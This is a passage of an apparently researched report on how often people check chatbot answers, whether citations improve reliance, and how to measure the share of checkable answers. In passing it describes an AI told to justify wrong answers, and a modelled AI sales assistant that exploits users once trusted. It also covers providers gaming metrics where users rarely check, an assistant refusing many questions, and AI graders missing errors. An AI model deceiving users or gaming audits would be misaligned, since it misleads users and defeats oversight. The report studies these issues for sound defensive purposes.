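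Pew's method could miss some checks. It recorded at most three links in each summary and looked only at the next page a person visited, so someone who ran a second search to compare answers counted as continuing to search. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, and the results may have changed by then. Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, which could explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoided that problem and still found a large fall in clicks.

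### What people do in a chat

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures how often users check Claude's answers within a conversation. An AI classifier recorded which of 11 behaviours the user showed in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, but built on or refined earlier replies in 85.7%.

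The classifier was given only the chat, so it could have missed users who checked an answer against a medicine leaflet or their own knowledge, or by running the code Claude had written. Many conversations may also have contained no fact worth checking, such as requests for help with a poem. On the other hand, a long conversation counted if the user checked just one answer, even if they accepted all the others. The share of factual answers that people check could therefore be well above or below 8.7%. The sample also left out conversations with only one question and answer, although many people would ask about a dose that way.

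Users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations in which Claude produced something such as a document or a program, and in 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that people may ask fewer questions about work that looks finished. It also notes that they may test such work elsewhere, or that facts may matter less in these tasks.

### What people say they do

Surveys give higher figures. In the Digital News Report 2026, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. Press Gazette reports that the share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. But the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report, gives a figure of 4%.

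Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets. Only 9% of them use chatbots for news, and 42% of that 9% is 3.8% of everyone surveyed. The 4% is low mainly because few people get news from chatbots. The corresponding 19% for search engines also depends on how many people use them, so it does not show that people who use search are more careful.

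The two groups are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts the 44% of chatbot users who trust AI-generated news with "only 4 percent" who regularly click through, as if both were shares of users. The article later explains that the small number of chatbot users accounts for part of the gap with search.

Even the 42% overstates how many people regularly check. Among those who click through from chatbots, 44% said they do so to verify the news, 43% to find out about the source, and 51% to get more detail. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that people may also misremember their habits or want to appear careful. A third of those who use chatbots for news said they ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable, so they rely on AI to do the checking.

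The survey's 42% is a share of people who use chatbots for news, while Pew's 1% is a share of visits to Google pages on any subject, so the gap between them does not prove that people exaggerate. A person who opens a source for one answer in five might also honestly call that "often".

### When a check is worth the time

Checking every answer would waste a lot of time, so a low rate is not in itself a fault. A check is worth making when

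error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a two-minute check catches 80% of the errors. Each check then has a 4% chance of catching one. It pays only if the error would cost the user more than 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 minutes, or something they value as much as 50 minutes of their time. The threshold changes a great deal with the circumstances:

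| Situation | Error rate | Chance of catching an error | Time to check | A check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer | 5% | 80% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| An answer that looks odd | 20% | 80% | 2 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| A subject the AI handles well | 1% | 80% | 2 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| A second chatbot that often repeats the first one's mistakes | 5% | 45% | 30 seconds | 22 minutes |
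| A legal answer that requires reading a judgment | 5% | 80% | 1 hour | 25 hours |

A weak check can be worthwhile if it is quick. Asking the second chatbot misses more than half of the errors, but it is worth doing at lower stakes than the two-minute check because it takes only 30 seconds. Once an error would waste more than about 86 minutes, the two-minute check is worth the extra time.

Someone who asks when a film came out usually loses nothing if the answer is wrong. Someone who might take twice the safe dose of paracetamol because of a wrong answer should read the packet, even if the chatbot gets such doses wrong only once in a thousand answers. At that error rate the threshold is a loss of about 42 hours, and an overdose can cause liver damage, which is far worse.

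Most Google searches are probably more like the question about the film, so opening few sources may be sensible. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen recorded how much a mistake would have harmed each user, so their figures cannot show whether people check too little. Better evidence of that would be finding that people check no more often when the stakes are high. The audit of medical overviews gives some reason to worry about this, because it found that sources were missing more often for high-risk questions. Those answers take longer to check, since the user must first find a source.

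The rule also assumes that people know the error rate, which they can learn only from their own checks or someone else's tests. A check may also lead them to reject a right answer. The 80% figure is only an assumption, and experiments are needed to find out whether checking improves people's judgement that much.

Users may also check too little because the harm from an error falls on other people. A customer who believed the false AI Overview about the Munich publishers could have bought from another shop. A two-minute check would hardly have been worthwhile for that customer, but the publisher would have lost a sale and some of its reputation. A user who reports an error may likewise help thousands of others but gain little personally. The rate of checking that suits each user can therefore be lower than the rate that would be best for everyone.

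### What spot checks catch

Suppose a user checks one answer in ten, chosen at random. As before, 5% of answers are wrong, and the user catches the error in 80% of the wrong answers they check. The chance that any given answer is wrong and the user catches the error is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4%. Over 200 answers, the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%.

These checks do little to protect the user from particular mistakes. On average, 10 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the user catches 0.8 errors and misses 9.2. The checks are more useful as evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong, but 20 checks are too few to provide much. If a chatbot got 17% of its answers wrong, a user would still find no errors in 20 checks about 5% of the time. A short run of checks that find no errors is therefore a poor reason to stop checking answers that could do serious harm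 if wrong.

Many users together learn much more than one user alone. If ten people each check one answer in ten, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one of them will catch an error in their combined 2,000 answers. A thousand such users would catch about 800 errors, or about 80 if they checked only one answer in a hundred.

Users are much more likely to catch some of a chatbot's errors than to catch a particular one. Suppose a chatbot always gives the wrong dose for one uncommon drug. If 50 users ask about it and each has a one-in-ten chance of checking the answer, there is a 98.5% chance that somebody catches the mistake. If only five ask, the chance is 34%. Some philosophers count other people's checks as support for a person's belief, but those checks protect people with unusual questions much less.

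These calculations also assume that people's checks fail independently, so they overstate the protection if everyone consults pages that copied from one another.

### When spot checks discipline a provider

A provider has a reason to prevent errors if it expects users to find them. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses a mathematical model to study when occasional checks are enough to keep the other party honest. It treats trust as checking less often, which separates how much people trust from how well the other party behaves. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) develops this distinction further. By this definition, people who stop opening sources trust more, whether or not the answers have become more reliable.

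In the model, two players meet repeatedly, and each chooses every round whether to cooperate or defect. An online sales assistant, for example, could cooperate by recommending what suits the customer or defect by pushing products the customer does not need. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the assistant. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1.

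A cautious player checks the other's behaviour every round, which lowers its own payoff by 0.25 each time, and defects after seeing a defection. A trusting player starts the same way but checks only a quarter of the time after three rounds of cooperation. If it discovers a defection, it goes back to checking every round. An exploiter cooperates until the other player trusts them, then defects every time.

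Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population whose members tend to copy successful players. Trusting players were the most common when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When the reduction was much larger, players who always defected took over. Trusting players also did badly if they hardly ever checked, because exploiters could take advantage of them for too long. If checking reduced payoffs at all, the best rate was between constant checking and almost none.

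The payoffs show why a few checks can be enough. In a game of exactly 50 rounds, 47 remain once the players trust each other. A player who keeps cooperating earns 47 from those rounds, leaving aside any checking costs. An exploiter earns 2 a round until the other player finds out. If the other player checks a quarter of the time, detection takes four rounds on average, so the exploiter earns only about 8. If the other player checks 2% of the time, the exploiter goes undetected for about 31 rounds on average and earns about 61. With these payoffs, exploiting earns less on average than cooperating once the other player checks more than about 3.4% of rounds.

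Occasional checks work only if the provider has enough future business to lose. In games of about 20 rounds with payoffs a thousand times larger, exploiters dominated and trusting players almost disappeared, because a single betrayal was worth so much. In longer games, trusting players did well even at high stakes. Occasional checks are therefore a weak safeguard for someone who uses a service once for an important decision.

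The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the other player defected. A chatbot user can't tell so easily, because even a careful provider's chatbot makes mistakes. Suppose a provider cuts corners and its error rate rises from 5% to 10%. The chance that a user who spot-checks 200 answers catches at least one error rises from 55% to 80%, so catching an error does not show that the provider has become careless. A thousand such users would catch about 1,600 errors instead of 800. That increase would be unmistakable if somebody collected their reports, but nobody sees it if users who find a mistake just look up the right answer.

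The provider must also lose something when people discover its errors. In the model, players punish defection by defecting, but a person who stops believing AI Overviews may keep using Google for everything else. The pressure on Google would then have to come from complaints, bad publicity or legal liability. The provider must be able to reduce its errors too, since punishing it for mistakes it can't prevent won't improve the answers.

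Checks have less effect if the provider can predict them. Han and colleagues assume that exploiters know exactly when the other player will start to trust them, which they describe as the worst case. A chatbot company can see which links people open in its product, so it could learn which subjects they rarely check and spend less on getting those answers right. Outside testers could make this riskier for the company by submitting questions on those subjects from ordinary accounts.

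These results come from a model, and Han and colleagues offer them as hypotheses to test in experiments. They recommend keeping checks easy by making a system's workings open to users or to expert auditors. Auditors could spend an hour reading a judgment that few users would have reason to read, then publish their findings for everyone who relies on the system.

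## Do citations and checking make reliance more accurate?

Checking an answer is worth the time only if it improves the user's decision. Citations and checks improve decisions when they lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A rise in trust alone doesn't show that decisions have improved, because people who trust an AI more may also accept more of its errors.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The user accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, so 62 of their final answers are right. If adding links makes them accept 90% of both kinds, they finish with 74 right answers. But they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they now accept 18 errors instead of 14. A good experiment therefore has to measure separately how often people accept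 right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Links that people trust without opening

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.7 for answers without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

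After adjusting for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a gain that small could easily be due to chance in a sample this size.

Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did this for about 10% of the answers that had citations, and they trusted those answers less. Seeing the address may have made them doubt the answer, or they may have looked because they already doubted it. Hovering over a random citation did not noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

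Stronger evidence that bad links raise trust comes from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed them text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it. The increase was about the same for valid links as for invented or broken ones, and it was larger among people without a college degree. Links clearly raised trust for three of the questions, but not for the one about vaccines.

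People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the AI text alone, but this did not make them trust bad links less. Another design, which coloured parts of the text to show how confident the AI was, lowered trust even when it marked some parts as high-confidence.

Both experiments measured trust, not whether people accepted right or wrong answers. They show that links can make an answer more convincing without giving readers a better reason to believe it. The audits described earlier found that leading models more often cite a real, on-topic page that does not support the claim. Readers would probably be at least as likely to trust such a link as a random one, because it looks more convincing.

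People can be satisfied with answers they have hardly checked. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students' click rate was at most about 12% for any system, but their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable estimate for other users.

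### When people open the source

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people accepted right and wrong AI answers. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI. The AI was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

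The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two use those figures to calculate how often people's final answers would be right if they accepted a more accurate AI's answers at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right if the AI is right 50% of the time | Final answers right if the AI is right 90% of the time |
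|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible, and people who saw no explanation or links accepted them more often than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

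By these figures, when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, people get more answers right with links and an explanation than with links alone. But they also accept more of the AI's errors. For a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting a right one, links alone might still be better.

Confidence was a poor guide to these effects. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links made people less likely to accept its answer but raised their average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. A researcher who measured only confidence could have concluded that the links made people more credulous.

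Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time. The figure was 24.2% for people who saw links but did not open them, and 19.5% when there were no links. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. People who opened a link also spent about a minute longer on the question.

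After opening a link, people still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to real, relevant pages, but the researchers had picked them at random from a longer list, so some pages may have lacked the necessary fact or made it hard to find. With invented or broken links, people would have had even less chance of finding the error. The use of real, relevant pages helps explain why links were more useful here than the trust experiments might suggest.

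Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves, which people could notice without opening a source. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions could account for some of this gap.

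### When the relevant passage is in view

Users who open a source still have to find the part that is relevant to the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping them find it. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation and asked them to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by an AI. Irons and colleagues excluded responses where people seemed not to have used this material, so the results show how well people judge answers when they do check.

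The last two columns are calculated from the group averages, taking exactly 30% of the answers as wrong.

| Material for checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 84% | about 81% |
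| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 98% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but the groups differed greatly in how they treated wrong answers. People given an AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, which helped only when the answer was right. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. They had actually instructed the AI that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes said that an answer was incorrect. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have done better.

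Paragraphs saved time compared with the full article but led people to reject more right answers. The paragraphs may have lacked some of the evidence needed to confirm an answer, especially one that summarised several parts of the article. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference was too small to be certain. For short answers, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate.

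The earlier calculation of when a check is worth the time assumed that checking catches 80% of errors. People shown the paragraphs caught about that many, but those who opened links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues caught only 37%. At that rate, a two-minute check of an ordinary answer is worth the time only if an error would waste more than about 108 minutes, instead of 50. The two experiments used different questions, but the gap suggests that showing users the right passage may matter as much as getting them to open the page. If a chatbot wrongly said that eight 1g paracetamol tablets a day were safe, users would be much less likely to miss the correct limit of four if the passage stating it appeared beside the answer than if they were given only a link to the NHS page.

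The relevant evidence may also be a calculation. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that shows how it calculated its figures. In the paper's example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their shopping carts. A panel shows that 67.3% of these visitors put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

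Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants saw claims with this panel, with the code behind the figures, or with no explanation, and rated them from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the first experiment every claim was right, and the panel raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. This result alone could not show that people were judging better, because a panel that made every claim more believable would have had the same effect.

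In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. The panel raised the average rating of correct claims from 1.11 to 2.79 and lowered that of wrong claims from 1.63 to −2.17. But the system had marked the errors in red, so participants may have accepted its markings without checking them. The system never marked a correct claim as wrong, so the experiment did not test whether participants would notice such a mistake.

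The code had no such marks, and people who saw it rated wrong claims 0.03 on average, compared with 1.63 among people who saw no explanation. They also rated right claims higher than that group did. This is better evidence that showing the work helps people judge for themselves, at least among participants like these, whose jobs involved data analysis. Both experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed to people, not what people would have done with them.

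### When people search for themselves

Users can also search for a claim online, which may turn up a source independent of the AI. This can backfire if the results repeat the error. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged whether recent news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

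The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | When people searched | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before judging | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | After a first judgement | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | After a first judgement, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | After a first judgement, on articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
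| 5 | Before judging, with their browsing recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Belief in true and false articles could rise together because participants could also answer that they couldn't tell. When people searched before judging, both rose by similar amounts, so searching made them more decided but not clearly better at telling true from false. When they searched after a first judgement, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed their rating to false.

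The search results help explain the harm. In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites, but not among those whose results all came from very reliable ones. People chose their own search terms, so this comparison does not prove that the poor results caused the false beliefs.

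The search terms made a large difference to the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did.

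A user who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine could have the same problem. If a false claim came from a group of copied pages, searching for the chatbot's wording may lead the user back to them. Searching for "paracetamol maximum dose" is therefore a better test than pasting in a chatbot's false statement that eight 1g tablets are safe. But this is an inference from experiments on news articles, the last of them from 2021, and Google's results have changed since.

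Searching has also reduced false beliefs. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking for information online. Their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

### Searching for the author instead of the claim

Fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar page to see what others say about the people behind it before spending time on the page itself. Teachers call this lateral reading. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts it with checklists on which readers assess the page's date, purpose and apparent authority. A misleading page can do well on such a checklist because its publisher controls most of what the reader examines.

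*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a trial in an urban school district that randomly assigned whole classes to lessons in lateral reading or to ordinary teaching. Students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. The lessons took six hours in 12th-grade (final-year) government classes in Lincoln, Nebraska, according to Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*. Stanford Graduate School of Education notes that the lead author, Sam Wineburg, founded the group that developed the curriculum. Replications by unconnected researchers would therefore be valuable.

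The college study compared 136 students who had lessons in lateral reading with 94 who did not. The students who had the lessons used the method more often and judged trustworthiness better.

One possible reason these students did better than the searchers in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues is that they searched for different things. A search for a website's publisher need not include the false claim's distinctive wording, so it is less likely to bring up pages that repeat the claim. The trials also measured how well students judged a site's credibility, which is a different skill from judging whether one of its articles is true, since a credible site can publish a mistake.

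A more recent trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, compared lessons in lateral reading with lessons in searching for evidence about a specific claim, among 2,666 adults in Germany. Both produced small improvements in telling good information from bad, although some could have been due to chance. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, so it is hard to attribute any lasting gain to the lessons. But the result suggests that searching for evidence about a claim need not backfire when people have learned how to do it.

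Lateral reading is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer. A user can look up who publishes a cited page, but even a credible page may not support the answer, and some answers have no links.

### What the user already knows

Knowledge affects both whether people notice that something is wrong and what they do about it, so the people who most need to check an answer may be the least able to do it. In the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, people with less digital skill were more likely to search by pasting in a false article's headline or web address. Someone who knows that paracetamol tablets come in different strengths is more likely to look for the strength on the cited page, while someone who doesn't may stop at the words "eight tablets".

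A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems to do little about this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false answers from AI. In one experiment it cites, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Telling users that a chatbot often confuses 500mg and 1g tablets, for instance, would give them something specific to check.

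Good answers from an AI may not be enough to make its users accurate either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical experiment in which people using advanced models identified relevant conditions less often than the models did on their own, and did no better than people using their usual sources of information.

The review separates three steps that experiments often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. If a warning doesn't change people's decisions, researchers who measure only those decisions can't tell whether people ignored the warning or checked the answer and missed the error.

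In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make checking easier have more reliable effects than general warnings. But they cite the same experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence that source links help, so the review does not independently confirm that finding.

The review found no study that varied an answer's subject to see whether people check riskier answers more closely. Researchers could test this by giving people answers about film dates and drug doses, with the same error rate for both, and recording which sources they open and which wrong answers they accept.

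## Is the share of answers that can be checked a usable indicator?

The share of checkable answers can be a useful indicator if whoever publishes it states the definition and reports other measures with it. Graders can estimate it from a sample of answers without recruiting users, so it seems suitable for a regulator who wants to follow a chatbot from month to month. Experiments with users are too slow for this, and companies have often replaced the models by the time researchers publish the results. Without a definition, the share means little, because sensible definitions give very different results for the same answers.

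### What goes into the fraction

The indicator is a simple fraction:

checkable share = answers that users could check ÷ answers that count

The share of answers that can be checked depends on which answers are included in the total. A poem, for instance, contains nothing to check. The number counted as checkable depends on whether a check requires only a link, a page that supports the answer, or an independent source. It also depends on who is checking and how long they have, since a lawyer with an hour can check a claim about a court judgment that a tenant with five minutes cannot.

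The figures in this example are invented. Each group of answers is part of the group above it.

| What the measurer counts | Answers | Share of all 1,000 answers | Share of the 700 factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that make a factual claim | 700 | 70% | 100% |
| Answers that carry citations | 500 | 50% | 71% |
| Answers whose citations support their central claims | 400 | 40% | 57% |
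| Answers that also have an independent source | 300 | 30% | 43% |
| Answers that the user checked | 30 | 3% | 4% |

A company could report that users can check 71% of its chatbot's answers, while a critic reports that users did check 3% of them. The critic's figure measures user behavior, so it belongs in a separate indicator.

The stricter rows leave out some answers that are easy to check. For example, a chatbot may give a paracetamol dose from its training, without a link, to a user who is holding the packet. If 100 of the 200 uncited factual answers were like this, at least 500 answers would have a supporting citation or an independent source, and the share would be at least 50% instead of 40% or 30%.

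A claim can also be checkable without being supported by its citation, because the cited page may contradict it. In the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported 89.0% of claims and contradicted another 2.7%. A reader who opened the right page could have discovered those errors. If both groups count as checkable, the share rises to 91.6%.

### Counting claims or counting answers

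Suppose the cited pages support each claim with a probability of 0.89, independently of the other claims. The chance that they support every claim is 0.89^5, or 56%, for an answer with five claims, and 31% for an answer with ten. Longer answers therefore do worse when auditors score whole answers instead of individual claims, even if each claim is equally likely to have support.

The difference between counting claims and counting whole answers explains much of the apparent conflict between two audits described earlier. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews lacked support, while Oumi found that 56% of correct overviews lacked full support. Xu and colleagues also reported figures for whole overviews, and Oumi also reported figures for individual claims.

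| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 11.0% | 33% |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58.1% | 56% of correct overviews |

The two audits nearly agree when their results are counted by overview. The overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each. If each claim's chance of being supported were independent of the others, about 22% of overviews of that length would have been fully supported, but 41.9% of all the overviews were. Some of the difference arises because overviews varied in length and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. Unsupported claims also tended to occur together. In 205 overviews, the pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

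The audits still differ by a factor of three when counted by claim, and what each one counted as a claim may explain part of this too. Xu and colleagues split compound sentences into single facts, while Oumi judged whole sentences. If a sentence contains three facts and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, all three will be supported about 70% of the time, which is close to Oumi's 67%. Oumi's sentences may have contained fewer than three facts, so the calculation only shows how large the effect could be.

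Oumi also used harder questions and checked only the linked passages, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches and checked whole pages. Oumi left out overviews with any link that did not point to a particular passage. The program that Xu and colleagues used missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews. If some of the missed facts lacked support, fewer than 41.9% of overviews were fully supported.

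The choice of questions can matter a great deal even within one subject. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but the audit included only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used realistic medical questions and estimated support at 56.7%. Neither figure is the checkable share of Google's health answers in general.

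### How a company could raise the share without helping users

If the indicator counted answers with citations, the company in the invented example could raise it from 50% to 70% by adding a link to each of the 200 uncited factual answers, even if the links supported nothing and nobody opened them. Counting only citations that support the central claims would remove the incentive to add such links, because the share would stay at 40%.

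A company can also inflate the share of supported claims. An answer in which the sources support eight of ten claims scores 80%. If the system adds ten obvious facts from the same pages, the answer scores 90%, although the two unsupported claims are still there. Counting only answers whose claims are all supported prevents this, but a company can then raise its score by splitting long answers into short ones. In the calculation above, splitting each ten-claim answer into two answers of five claims would raise the share from 31% to 56%. Measuring only central claims makes both kinds of manipulation harder, provided that the company does not decide which claims are central.

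A company could probably also raise the share by answering fewer questions on difficult subjects. Google, for example, showed an overview for only 13.7% of the searches by Xu and colleagues. Answering fewer questions might be an improvement, because an unsupported answer can be worse than none, but it might also leave people without help. AVA-AI, an assistant for policy research described by Karnatak and colleagues, declined 40% to 70% of questions when it could draw on about 50 reports, but fewer than 10% when it could draw on more than 4,000. A share calculated only from answered questions would not reflect this change, so auditors should publish the refusal rate beside it.

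None of these rules makes people open links. If the share of supporting citations rises but users catch no more errors, the extra citations have not yet made users' reliance on the answers more accurate.

### High stakes, trivial questions and advice

A single share can hide poor results where mistakes are most harmful. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's factual answers are low-stakes and users could check 85% of them. The other 10% are high-stakes, and users could check only 30%. The overall share is 79.5%. If each high-stakes answer counts ten times as much, the share falls to 56%. The factor of ten is a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from a sample, so publishing the 85% and the 30% separately is more informative.

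Separate figures for low-stakes and other questions also help show when a growing proportion of trivial questions has raised the overall share. If low-stakes questions grew from 90% to 95% of the total, the overall share would rise to 82% even if neither group improved. Auditors can prevent this by keeping the mix of questions fixed when they compare months. They can also leave out answers that would not affect what a user does, though people will disagree about some cases.

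Advice is harder to check because it may have no settled right answer. Vardi and Sedoc, for example, asked models whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets at one with 1,000, a question that no reference book answers. Auditors can leave such questions out of the checkable share, but they should report how many they left out.

Vardi and Sedoc's stability test could provide a separate indicator. A recommendation that changes when someone repeats or rewords the question gets the lowest grade, however well it does in the later tests. Out of 100 recommendations from each model, 25 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 81 from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got this grade. A model's stated confidence was not a safe substitute for the test. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100% confidence in their advice about the venues, and both got the lowest grade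 for it.

The test takes about 30 further queries for each recommendation, so an auditor could run it on a sample but few users would do it themselves. It can also overstate stability, because the model might give different advice in a situation the testers did not try. A stable recommendation may still be bad, so this figure should not be added to the checkable share.

### When an AI does the grading

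Reading thousands of cited pages takes a lot of work, so auditors often use AI graders. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports tests of such graders on legal citations. The models were good at catching easy errors, but their success rate was 16 to 63 percentage points lower on hard ones, which required them to compare the cited page with a specific proposition. Stricter instructions led them to flag valid citations too. When the models missed a hard error in a passage with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search could have found many of these errors.

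AI graders can also miss what an answer leaves out. Karnatak and colleagues report that in IatroBench, the medical benchmark, an AI judge found no harm from missing help in 73% of the responses a physician had rated harmful.

People can correct for such mistakes by grading some of the same answers. Suppose an AI grader passes 95% of the answers that users could check and wrongly passes 30% of those they could not. In the low-stakes group from the earlier example, the grader would pass 85% of answers, which is almost exactly the true share. In the high-stakes group, where the true share is 30%, it would pass 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 30% = 49.5%. This second figure is much too high because the high-stakes group contains many more answers that the grader could wrongly pass.

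If people have measured both pass rates, they can recover the true share:

true share = (reported share − wrong pass rate) ÷ (correct pass rate − wrong pass rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.495 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.30. The correction works only if the pass rates apply to the answers in question. A grader may well do worse on specialist subjects, so people need to grade some answers from each group.

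### Measuring what users and companies achieve

Using the checkable share as an indicator assumes that people can use the ways of checking available to them. Researchers could test this by planting errors in answers and counting how many of them users catch. They would also have to count the correct answers that users reject. The test would need volunteers, and the errors would have to be corrected straight away, because planting an error such as a wrong dose in a working chatbot could harm its users.

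Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes automated checks on an AI system that answers questions from a database. The experimenters planted 480 errors of eight kinds. Four of the checks stopped every planted error of the kind they targeted, while checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also held back at least a third of the unaltered answers, all of which the experimenters had labelled correct. People may not show the same gap, but an experiment with crude planted errors could easily overestimate their ability to catch real errors too.

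Professionals can be very effective at catching real errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. However, a clinician who was in the consultation already knows what the note should contain, while someone asking about an unfamiliar drug doesn't know what the answer should say. Even professionals found omissions especially hard to spot.

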